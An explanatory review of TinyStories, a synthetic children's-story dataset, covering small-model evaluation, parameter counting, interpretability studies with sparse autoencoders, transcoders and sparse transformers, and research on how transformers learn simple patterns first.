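# TinyStories: small language models as a testbed for interpretability and training research

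## What is TinyStories, and how can such small models write coherent stories?

TinyStories is a dataset of roughly two million short children's stories in English, written by OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were prompted to use words a three-year-old would understand. In *TinyStories*, the Microsoft researchers Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small language models on these stories and found that the models could write several paragraphs of grammatical, consistent narrative. Training each model takes at most 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so researchers can train many variants and study their internal workings. Eldan and Li ran a few scaling experiments and took a first look at the models' individual components.

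### From tokens to stories

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a whole word or a fragment of one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its smallest version represents each one as a vector of 768 numbers, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. The length of that vector is the hidden size, or width. The model looks up each token's vector in a row of a table, and the numbers in this table are the embedding parameters.

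The vectors then pass through a stack of identical transformer layers, also called blocks. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the vector for "she" can include information from "Lily" two sentences back. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, usually to four times the hidden size, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and shrinks the result back to the hidden size. The units in the expanded layer are the MLP neurons. Only attention moves information between positions in the text, so a one-layer model has just one step for gathering information from earlier tokens.

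After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Validation loss measures how well the model predicts stories kept out of training. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.02 nats means the correct token typically got a probability of about 13 per cent, and a loss of 1.18 means about 31 per cent.

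### The puzzle, and the stories written to solve it

In early 2023, GPT-2 small and its open-source counterpart GPT-Neo small, with about 125 million parameters each, could rarely keep a text consistent for more than a few words, even after long training on web text. Coherent English might need more parameters, or web text might be the problem, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to store many facts as well as learn how sentences work. To separate these explanations, Eldan and Li kept grammar, plot and simple reasoning in the training data but narrowed the range of subjects and words.

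A large model asked for two million children's stories writes the same few again and again. Eldan told Quanta Magazine (*Tiny Language Models Come of Age*) that when GPT-4 had no more specific prompt, about a fifth of its stories were about children who go to the park and are scared of the slides. To vary the stories, he had GPT-4 draft a list of about 1,500 basic nouns, verbs and adjectives, short enough for him to check himself. For each story, a program randomly drew one verb, one noun and one adjective from the list, along with plot features such as a dialogue, a twist or a bad ending.

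One prompt required the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", along with dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 produced a story about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder shakes the building and the roof falls on the decorations. A request for a typical bedtime story would be unlikely to produce this plot. The random words lead the generator to write more unusual stories, and many combinations are possible. If the list held 500 words of each kind, it would allow 125 million.

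Eldan and Li also released TinyStories-Instruct, which puts instructions before each story. The instructions are a random mix of a short summary, plot features, words to include and a sentence to include. A model trained on this dataset can write a story to fit new instructions.

### Grading with GPT-4

Eldan and Li had GPT-4 mark the models' stories as a teacher would, because most benchmarks check for a single right answer and are little help in judging a story. They called this method GPT-Eval. They prepared about 50 story openings by hand, usually stopping mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times at temperature 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is; at zero the model always picks the most likely one.) GPT-4 wrote a short assessment of each completion, then marked it out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.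 Models trained on TinyStories-Instruct were given 50 sets of instructions instead of the openings, and GPT-4 marked how well their stories followed them.

The averages below are a selection from the 2023 results.

| Model | Validation loss | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size 64, 12 layers | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.84 | 4.75 | 4.34 |
| Hidden size 128, 12 layers | 1.62 | 7.25 | 6.02 | 7.20 | 6.94 |
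| Hidden size 256, 8 layers | 1.38 | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 | 7.92 |
| Hidden size 768, 1 layer | 1.54 | 7.35 | 6.00 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| Hidden size 768, 2 layers | 1.31 | 8.01 | 6.68 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| Hidden size 768, 8 layers | 1.18 | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 | 8.36 |
| GPT-2 large (774M parameters) | – | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 | – |
| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 | 9.31 |

Doubling the hidden size from 64 to 128 raises the consistency score from 4.75 to 7.20, a much larger gain than in grammar. Adding a second layer at hidden size 768 raises the instruction-following score from 5.81 to 7.97. The best small models come close to GPT-4 in grammar and consistency but are well behind it in creativity. During training, grammar levels off first, while consistency and creativity are still improving.

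GPT-4 is an odd choice of judge because it wrote part of the training data and, in the last row, graded its own work. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked a comparison with human graders, though he doubted that any bias would affect comparisons between models trained on similar stories. That reasoning doesn't cover the comparison with GPT-2. Eldan and Li made one allowance for GPT-2 by cutting off its output where it began to repeat itself. But the openings were from children's stories, and the small models were trained on millions of these, while GPT-2's training data included them only as part of a broad mix of web text. Timothy Nguyen of DeepMind told the magazine that, similarly, a toddler who trains only on toddler tasks might well beat an adult at them.

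The scores show that a very small model can write this kind of story. To test whether the data made the difference, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, compared models of the same size trained on different text. They trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters on TinyStories, on FineWeb (a standard collection of web text) and on two new sets of stories by the open model Llama 3.1. The first new set copied the TinyStories recipe. For the second, they asked for stories aimed at college-educated readers and supplied words such as "verisimilitude" and "ephemeral".

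The models trained on web text struggled, as expected. The models trained on college-level stories came out about as coherent as those trained on children's stories, and became coherent sooner in training. This is good evidence for Eldan and Li's claim that narrow data lets a small model write coherently, but the childish vocabulary they also credited seems to have little to do with it. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that n-gram diversity, the variety of short word sequences in the training text, was a better predictor of coherence. Stories from a template reuse the same sequences, so a model has fewer patterns to learn. They also found that the models lost their coherence when given openings of an unfamiliar kind.

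### Are the models copying?

If repetition makes the stories easy to learn, the models might be copying them from the training data. Eldan and Li considered three levels of copying: reproducing a story exactly, reproducing it with the names or places changed (simple template matching), and reusing an abstract plot with new details (complex template matching).

They tested for exact copies and changed names by counting shared word sequences. They took 100 stories from the training set, kept roughly the first 40 per cent of each, and had the models write new endings. Their main measure was the share of word pairs in a new ending that also occur in some comparison text:

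overlap = (word pairs in the new ending that also occur in the comparison text) ÷ (all word pairs in the new ending)

The new endings mostly had low overlap with the original ones. Most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li also searched the whole dataset for the story nearest to each new ending and usually found nothing close. In the example they give, the nearest story has an overlap of 0.29.

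The opening in that example comes from a training story, and in it Tim annoys Jen and her doll with a noisy toy laser. In the nearest other training story, Tom annoys Lila and her doll with a noisy horn. The two stories have nearly the same plot but share few phrases, so counting matching word sequences would miss the similarity.

Eldan and Li also tested whether a model could follow a combination of instructions it hadn't seen in training. They trained it on a version of TinyStories-Instruct in which no entry had both a list of words and a summary, then gave it both at once. In their printed example, the summary describes a bus that envies a shiny car, has an operation to go faster and ends up friends with the car, and the words are "come", "road" and "sad". The model's story uses all three words and ends in friendship, but leaves out the operation. The model could evidently combine the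 two kinds of instruction, though one example is little evidence of how reliably it can do so.

This evidence makes a strong case against plain copying. Eldan and Li acknowledge that they cannot rule out complex template matching, because there is no good measure of whether a plot is new. They add that the dataset may already contain nearly every plot of this kind, in which case a model could hardly avoid reusing one. That is quite plausible, given how repetitive the dataset is.

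### How small is small?

Eldan and Li's main claim is about models with a hidden size of 256 and "below 10 million total parameters". Whether the models are that small depends on how you count the vocabulary.

Call the hidden size h. The attention part of a layer needs four matrices of h × h numbers, and the MLP needs two of h × 4h, which makes 12h² per layer. (The exact formula for GPT-2 in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* adds another 13h per layer, too little to matter here.) The embedding table adds h numbers for every token in the vocabulary. For a hidden size of 256 and 8 layers:

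- the layers take 12 × 8 × 256² ≈ 6.3 million parameters;
- a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens adds 10,000 × 256 ≈ 2.6 million, for a total of 8.9 million;
- a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds 50,257 × 256 ≈ 12.9 million, for a total of 19.2 million.

Eldan and Li explain in a footnote that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens of GPT-Neo's vocabulary. Counted that way, the model has fewer than 10 million parameters, as they claim. With the full vocabulary, it has nearly twice that limit, and two thirds of its parameters are in the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token.

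The best-known released model, TinyStories-33M, has the full embedding table. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) list it with 4 layers, a hidden size of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a total of 68 million parameters. By the formula, the layers have 28.3 million parameters and the embeddings have 38.6 million. Vectors that encode each token's position make up most of the small remainder. The file size supports the larger count, since the weights file listed on Hugging Face's *TinyStories-33M* page is 291 megabytes, while 33 million four-byte numbers would take up 132. Finke and colleagues attribute the gap between the model's name and its total size to the naming, which leaves out embedding parameters. They ask researchers looking for the smallest model that writes grammatical English to count all parameters.

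Their advice is sensible for comparing models, but the full parameter count overstates how many parameters these models use. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), only about 29,000 of the tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary occur in TinyStories, so about 21,000 rows of the embedding table are for tokens that never appear in training. A cleaner solution is to build a vocabulary for the stories themselves. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens for models of roughly 0.25 to 2 million parameters, because the standard table would have been much larger than the layers under study. At a hidden size of 256, the smaller table would have about half a million parameters.

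### Width and depth

Eldan and Li also studied how best to allocate a small number of parameters, and concluded that knowledge of facts depends more on hidden size, while keeping track of context depends more on the number of layers. Part of the evidence comes from short prompts written by hand. In one, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag. She takes out the apple, gives it to Jack, and reaches in again. A model with 8 layers and 8.3 million parameters continues with the carrot, but a single-layer model with 21 million parameters has Alice take out the apple again. The single-layer model failed every context prompt but got some facts right, while a model with hidden size 64 and 8 layers failed every factual prompt but kept track of context several times.

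This evidence is thin because it comes from only nine factual prompts and six on context. The results are also erratic. Given a prompt about what language people speak in France, the 8.3-million-parameter model produced the right answer, but a 28-million-parameter model produced "English". Eldan and Li call the findings preliminary.

Their table of scores allows a fairer comparison. Parameters in the layers grow with the number of layers times the square of the hidden size, so a model with half the width can have four times the layers for the same cost. (The wider model still has a larger embedding table.)

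| Parameters in the layers | Narrow and deep | Consistency | Wide and shallow | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6M | 128 wide, 8 layers | 7.10 | 256 wide, 2 layers | 7.20 |
| 6.3M | 256 wide, 8 layers | 8.02 | 512 wide, 2 layers | 7.90 |
| 12.6M | 512 wide, 4 layers | 8.50 | 1,024 wide, 1 layer | 7.47 |
| 25.2M | 512 wide, 8 layers | 8.95 | 1,024 wide, 2 layers | 8.52 |

Compared with two-layer models, the deeper models score no higher at the smallest size and only 0.43 higher at the largest. Compared with the one-layer model, the deeper model scores a full point higher in consistency, and 8.34 rather than 6.09 in instruction-following. Most of the benefit of depth in these models therefore seems to come from having more than one layer. A likely reason is that the heads in a second layer can use what the first layer has gathered, whereas a single layer can only look back at the raw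 tokens.

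## What can researchers see inside models trained on TinyStories?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's output by how its internal parts work. They took up TinyStories because the dataset and models are public and new models are quick to train. By late 2023 one project was recruiting volunteers to list everything the models can do, so that others could look for the mechanism behind each ability. The models are also a useful middle ground between large language models, which are too complicated to explain in full, and the toy networks that researchers can explain, which mostly do hand-made tasks such as modular arithmetic that involve no natural language (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026, *Sparse Transformer*). In *SimpleStories*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Finke (2025) described TinyStories as "widely used as a toy setup" and counted 23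 search results for the name on that forum.

### The first look in 2023

Eldan and Li first studied attention heads, using a model they trained with a single layer, a hidden size of 1,024 and 16 heads. They mapped which tokens each head drew on in a short story about Lucy and Tom, who look for a banana in the park. In several heads, each token draws on the token a fixed number of places back. Other heads depend on meaning. In one, "the" and "a" draw on "banana", in another they draw on "park", and in a third most words draw on the names "Tom" and "Lucy". This division makes sense because nearby words are often enough to predict "and" or a comma, but a character's name may last have appeared several sentences ago. Attention maps don't fully explain the model's predictions, though. In the "banana" head, even the "the" before "park" draws on "banana", and the model still writes "park".

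To study individual neurons, Eldan and Li ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through a 1-million-parameter model with a hidden size of 64, and listed the tokens on which a given neuron fired most strongly. One neuron fired on pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, another on action verbs and a third on adjectives. The neuron with the highest activation fired where a story introduces its main character. They did the same with two neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and could see no role for either.

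This is very little evidence, given that the small model has about 2,000 neurons and GPT-2 XL has some 300,000. The comparison was also unfair to GPT-2 XL, because a neuron that fires on computer code or sports reports would show no pattern in a handful of children's stories. And a list of a neuron's strongest firings leaves out other text that makes the neuron fire weakly. Eldan and Li called the evidence preliminary.

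### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in language models are hard to read in this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. Text has far more features worth representing than the model has neurons, so the model stores each feature as a direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, so a single neuron responds to a mixture of features. The interference is tolerable because only a few features are present at any one token.

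A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It takes the vector of activations at one token, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in f gives the strength of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that entry adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total size of f, so the SAE learns to reconstruct x with few active entries. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest numbers in f (TopK). Researchers then label an entry by looking at the text that activates it, much as Eldan and Li did with neurons.

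The pressure to keep few entries active can cause a side effect called feature absorption. Nabeshima (2024) studied it in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, training SAEs of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 entries, on a 4-layer TinyStories model. In the SAE with 300 entries, one entry is active on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry often skips Lily and Sue, because those names now have their own entries. The "Lily" entry can include the "female" direction, so the SAE uses one fewer active entry by leaving the general one off. Someone who looked only at the 1,000-entry SAE might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

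Nabeshima's remedy is to nest the dictionaries like Russian dolls. At each training step the SAE has to reconstruct x several times, each time with only the first m entries of its dictionary, and the errors add up:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂(first m entries)‖², summed over several values of m, plus the sparsity penalties

An early entry for female words can't depend on a later entry for Lily, because some of the reconstructions leave out the later entry. In a nested SAE with 25,000 entries, Nabeshima found an entry whose activity correlated at 0.98 with that of the original female-words entry. In an ordinary SAE of the same size, the closest match was active only on forms of "she". The nested SAE reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than an ordinary SAE of the same size, and often about as accurately as one 0.4 times its size.

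Another group independently had the same idea and chose the same name, in the post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. The two groups then combined their work. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It measured absorption by checking how often an entry for a first letter, such as words that begin with E, fails to activate on one of those words. With 40 entries active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for a standard one. The nested SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for the standard one. Both the problem and the remedy therefore carried over to a much larger model trained on far more varied text.

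TinyStories is also useful because researchers know roughly what is missing from it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when its input is unlike its training data. Such input is hard to find for a model trained on much of the web, but machine-written stories should contain almost no typos. The researchers therefore trained a 25-million-parameter model on TinyStories letter by letter, trained SAEs on its activations, and added typos to a growing share of the input words. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more SAE dictionary entries were active in the sixth layer.

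They also found more active entries in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, when they put typos into exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent when 5 per cent of the words had typos. Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra entries as spurious concepts that the model infers from the text. That may be right, but some of the increase could arise because the SAEs handle unfamiliar activations poorly, since those on the small model had also been trained only on clean stories.

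### Training a model to be readable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives only an estimate of a model's features, and researchers can't check it because the true features are unknown. Two groups have instead used TinyStories to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, added gates to the 3-million-parameter TinyStories architecture. During training, the model made each prediction twice, once normally and once with only the few most relevant neurons and attention heads switched on, and it was trained to do well at both. After training, the researchers switched the gates off, which left an ordinary transformer. Its neurons were more specialised than those of a model trained without gates, and it predicted text almost as well. Surprisingly, its total activation was higher, so interpretable neurons don't seem to require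 low overall activation.

Korznikov and colleagues keep the restriction in place permanently. Their Sparse Transformer has five layers and a hidden size of 256. An ordinary model of that width has 1,024 neurons per layer. The Sparse Transformer has 8,192, but at each token only the eight that fire most strongly keep their values:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)), with K = 8

Each neuron has an input vector, a row of V_in, that determines when it fires, and an output vector, a column of V_out, that it adds to the token's vector. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list. Using an SAE assumes that activations have this form, and here researchers can check the vectors it finds against the list.

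The model's validation loss is 1.466, about the same as a dense model (one with no limit on firing) with 1,024 neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models in all and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the hidden size. By this formula, making a layer about 2.3 times as wide compensates for cutting K from 64 to 8, which the researchers take as a sign that larger readable models are feasible. But the Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss.

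To measure how readable each model's neurons were, the researchers picked 100 of them at random. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the passages where it fired most strongly, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages made the neuron fire. The AutoInterp score is the fraction of passages GPT-4o-mini classified correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on firing | AutoInterp score |
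|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 per token | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Smallest dense | 256 | none | 0.565 |

The smallest dense model's score counts against the 2023 claim that small size makes neurons readable. The model has 256 neurons per layer, as many as Eldan and Li's 1-million-parameter model would have with the usual fourfold expansion, and it scores barely above chance. The widest dense model scores highest. Eldan and Li probably saw a few neurons at their most readable. Korznikov and colleagues scored no model trained on web text, so their results don't test Eldan and Li's comparison with GPT-2 XL.

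They also examined 20 random neurons of the Sparse Transformer by hand and found a recognisable theme in every one. One fires on mentions of loud noises, another on planning verbs such as "discuss", and another on the lesson a character learns at the end of a story. The themes are clearest where a neuron fires strongly. For instance, one neuron fires on the colon or dash just before a surprise, in phrases like "something they had never seen before:". At about a tenth of its peak strength, it also fires on "it" and "that" in sentences where no surprise follows.

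### A circuit of eleven neurons

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues looked for one behind a sentence adapted from Eldan and Li's work, "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by how much each one affects that probability, then searched for a small group that could produce it, using two measures:

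faithfulness = P("eat") with only the circuit's neurons working ÷ P("eat") in the full model

completeness = P("eat") with only the circuit's neurons switched off ÷ P("eat") in the full model

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit of 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons reached 0.95 and 0.2. With only those 11 working, "eat" still has a probability of about 0.94, and without them it falls to about 0.19. Switching off 11 random neurons changes almost nothing.

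The circuit works in roughly three steps:

- In the first layer, neurons fire on the words "for", "something" and "to".
- In the first two layers, other neurons represent a named character and a state related to hunger.
- In the last three layers, neurons promote verbs in general and "eat" in particular.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this interpretation by forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is better evidence than a list of passages where a neuron fires, because it shows that the neuron affects the output in a way that matches its label. However, the circuit includes only MLP neurons. The attention heads that carry "hungry" to the end of the sentence stay active throughout but aren't part of the circuit.

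They then tried 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons each. Fourteen circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and over all 16 prompts the median size of a successful circuit was 12 neurons. The circuit behind "door" in "She put on her shoes and ran out the" needs 49 neurons, while three are enough to produce "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Switching those three off still leaves about 90 per cent of the probability of "mirror", so other neurons must be able to do the same job. In such cases a small circuit is enough to produce the answer but doesn't fully explain it. All 16 prompts have an obvious next word, to which the model gives a probability above 0.8, so less predictable sentences may well need larger circuits.

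### Testing SAEs against known neurons

Because the Sparse Transformer's neurons can be inspected directly, Korznikov and colleagues could test whether an SAE finds them. They compared the SAE with a transcoder. Both use a large dictionary with few active entries, but the SAE reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicts it from the layer's input. They trained both on the third layer, with 8,192 entries and eight active at a time, matching the layer's neurons.

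For each true neuron, they found the dictionary entry whose output vector points in the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder's error in reproducing the layer's output was also about a quarter of the SAE's.

One objection is that the transcoder could in principle copy the layer exactly, because both multiply the input by a matrix, keep the largest values and multiply by a second matrix. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the layer also suits the SAE, because the layer's outputs are sums of a few vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. They also changed the rule for which entries stay active so that it no longer matched the layer's.

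| Rule for active entries | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per token, as in the layer | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| 4 per token | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 per token | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| 8 on average over a batch | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Nested (Matryoshka) | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder's similarity is at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every row. The proposed explanation is that an SAE can achieve low error with entries that are geometrically convenient but have no role in the model, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does with its input.

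This answers only part of the objection. The changed rules alter how many entries stay active, but the transcoder still has the layer's basic shape. The SAE also has a harder job in one respect, because it has to infer which neurons fired from the sum of their vectors, whereas the transcoder gets the input that determines which ones fire. The result is a good reason to prefer transcoders for layers like this one, but it is much less certain that they have the same advantage on an ordinary dense layer.

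The nested SAE recovers the neurons worst of all, despite its good results on Gemma, but the two tests measure different things. Nesting protects general concepts such as "female word", while this test counts only matches with individual neurons, many of which are very specific.

### Making polysemantic neurons on purpose

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test the idea of superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the same third layer, which has eight times as many. If superposition is right, each dense neuron should combine many of the sparse ones.

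For each dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons account for 80 per cent of its association with the original layer. One dense neuron combines four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". These four promote different continuations, such as parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". Each sparse neuron is concentrated in only about 20 dense ones. The dense neurons' weights also resemble a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons they combine, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled comparison.

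The difference between 150 and 20 is mostly arithmetic. There are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, so each dense neuron must have about eight times as many partners as each sparse neuron. The small number of partners per sparse neuron is more informative, because an unstructured mixture would spread each one over far more than 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons. So compressing a sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons of the kind the theory predicts. But an ordinary model learns its dense neurons directly from text, with no sparse layer to copy, and this experiment can't show that they become polysemantic for the same reason.

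## What has TinyStories shown about how language models learn?

Researchers have also used TinyStories to study training itself. The dataset is small enough that they can count every short word sequence in it and repeat a training run several times.

Eldan and Li ran the first experiments on how models learn from TinyStories in 2023. With a fixed amount of computation, you can train a large model for a few steps or a small model for many. They looked for the best model size at several computation budgets, and it seemed to follow a power law, growing in proportion to the budget raised to a fixed power. Large language models show a similar pattern, but Eldan and Li had only a few data points. They also varied the number of attention heads while keeping width and depth fixed, and found that more heads helped slightly. Later studies looked at what a model learns first and in which of its weights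 the learning happens.

### Predictions from counts

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to describe a transformer's predictions with simple rules based on counts. An N-gram rule turns the last few tokens of the context into a pattern. It can keep a token, drop it, or ignore its identity, so that any token may stand in its place. The prediction then comes from the training data:

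P(next token) = (times the pattern occurs followed by that token) ÷ (times the pattern occurs)

Suppose the context is "the tired dog" and the next word might be "slept". With invented counts, three of the possible rules give these predictions:

| Rule | Pattern | Occurrences | Followed by "slept" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every token | the tired dog | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Drop "tired" | the dog | 10,000 | 300 | 0.03 |
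| Ignore the identity of "tired" | the (any word) dog | 4,000 | 200 | 0.05 |

The first pattern is the most specific, but long patterns from a new story often don't appear in the training data. Dropping or ignoring a token leaves a pattern that appears often enough to be counted.

There are 378 different rules that use up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen compared them with a 160-million-parameter model, far larger than the released TinyStories models, on about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories. For each prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. He measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the vocabulary, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. He then checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely token. The table gives the percentage of matches.

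| Rules to choose from | Up to 1 token | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or ignore | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Keep or drop | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Keep only the most recent tokens | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| One fixed back-off rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

The back-off rule always uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data. When Nguyen chose rules by the largest difference on any single token, the best match rose from 78 to 79 per cent. The same method gave a 68 per cent match for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

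These figures are high, but Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model and not an explanation, because he chooses each rule after seeing the model's prediction and cannot tell in advance which of the 378 will fit. The last two rows of the table use the same counts, but in the last row the choice of rule is fixed beforehand, and the match is nine points lower, at 56.7 per cent. This lower figure is the better guide to how well simple counting predicts what the model will do.

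Having more rules also makes a lucky match more likely. A set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary would always contain the model's top choice. Nguyen responds that the average distance falls from 0.381 with rules that use only recent tokens to 0.274 with all 378 rules. Extra rules can only lower this distance, but rules that matched only the top token by luck wouldn't lower it much.

He did find a way to predict when a rule will fit, but not which rule will fit. He trained five models on the same stories in different orders. Where the five models made similar predictions, some rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training data.

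### Simple patterns first

Nguyen also tracked how far the model's predictions were from the rules during training. The predictions first move closer to the rules in general. Later they move away from rules with up to four tokens of context but keep approaching those with six or seven. The model thus learns short patterns first and then replaces them with longer ones.

This led him to a new test for overfitting, which happens when a model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. Researchers normally detect it by testing the model on text kept out of training. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, long enough to overfit, and measured its loss when it could see only the last few tokens. This short-context loss eventually rose on the training stories as well as on new ones. He suggests that the model was losing short patterns as it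 memorised long passages. A developer could therefore measure the loss on short snippets of the training text and stop training when it starts to rise, without holding back any data. He demonstrated the test on only one overfitted model, so it isn't clear how reliably it finds the right moment to stop.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, measured complexity by how many tokens act together, however far apart they are. In "Tom was not hungry, so he ___ the cake", the words "not" and "hungry" together make "refused" likely, though neither does so alone. Counting the missing word, this is an interaction among three tokens. The researchers made copies of some of the stories that keep only interactions among up to 3, 9 or 33 tokens, and used them to test an ordinary model as it trained:

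1. They trained a restricted transformer to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Its attention depends only on the positions of the words, and it squares the values that pass from one layer to the next. Each layer adds up contributions from separate tokens, and squaring a sum multiplies those contributions in pairs. With n layers, at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens can interact, which gives 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.
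2. They took 620 test stories and went through them 20 times, hiding one word at a time. The restricted model proposed a replacement, and a standard sampling method decided whether to accept it.
3. They trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories and measured its loss on each set of copies along the way.

The copies limited to three tokens are barely English. One includes "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The nine-token copies have longer stretches that make sense, such as "could not play in the park".

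The ordinary model had four layers and also learned by filling in hidden words. For about the first 6,000 training steps, its loss was the same on all the copies. The model hardly improved on the three-token copies after 10,000 steps and stopped improving on the nine-token copies after about 30,000, but it was still improving on the 33-token copies when training ended at 100,000. Rende and colleagues found the same order in a two-layer model that predicts the next token, although its loss on the simpler copies levelled off within the first 500 steps. They repeated the experiment on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and again the model stopped improving on the simpler copies first.

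A flat curve doesn't quite prove that a model has finished learning the simple interactions. As the model learns what real stories are like, its loss on the garbled copies should rise, which could hide further progress. The researchers mainly worry that their sampling method may have left unwanted correlations in the copies, though the losses were similar when they ran it for 70 rounds instead of 20. Nguyen found much the same order of learning with a very different method, so the general conclusion seems fairly secure.

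### A formula for the early weights

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what a transformer's weights should look like early in training. At each step, training changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, which it finds from the gradient. When the weights start close to zero, the gradient consists of one dominant part, the leading term, plus corrections that are small at first and build up later. The researchers showed that the leading terms depend only on word statistics in the training text. After s steps with learning rate η, the weights are roughly:

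output weights ≈ sη · B

value weights ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² · ΦᵀBᵀ

attention weights ≈ (3·C(s,4) + 2·C(s,3))η⁴ · Q

The attention weights determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, the value weights determine what it takes from them, and the output weights turn the result into a prediction. C(s,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s. B, Φ and Q are tables with a row and a column for every word:

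- B records how often one word directly follows another. In TinyStories, "red" goes with "ball" and "truck".
- Φ records how often one word appears anywhere before another, so "fish" goes with "pond" and "lake".
- Q combines these with a measure of which words are interchangeable because they tend to follow the same words, such as "happy", "sad" and "excited". It is high for an earlier word that helps to predict what comes next.

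The formulas also suggest why models learn simple patterns first. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the factors in front of the three tables are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. The model should therefore learn which word follows which long before it learns which earlier words to use.

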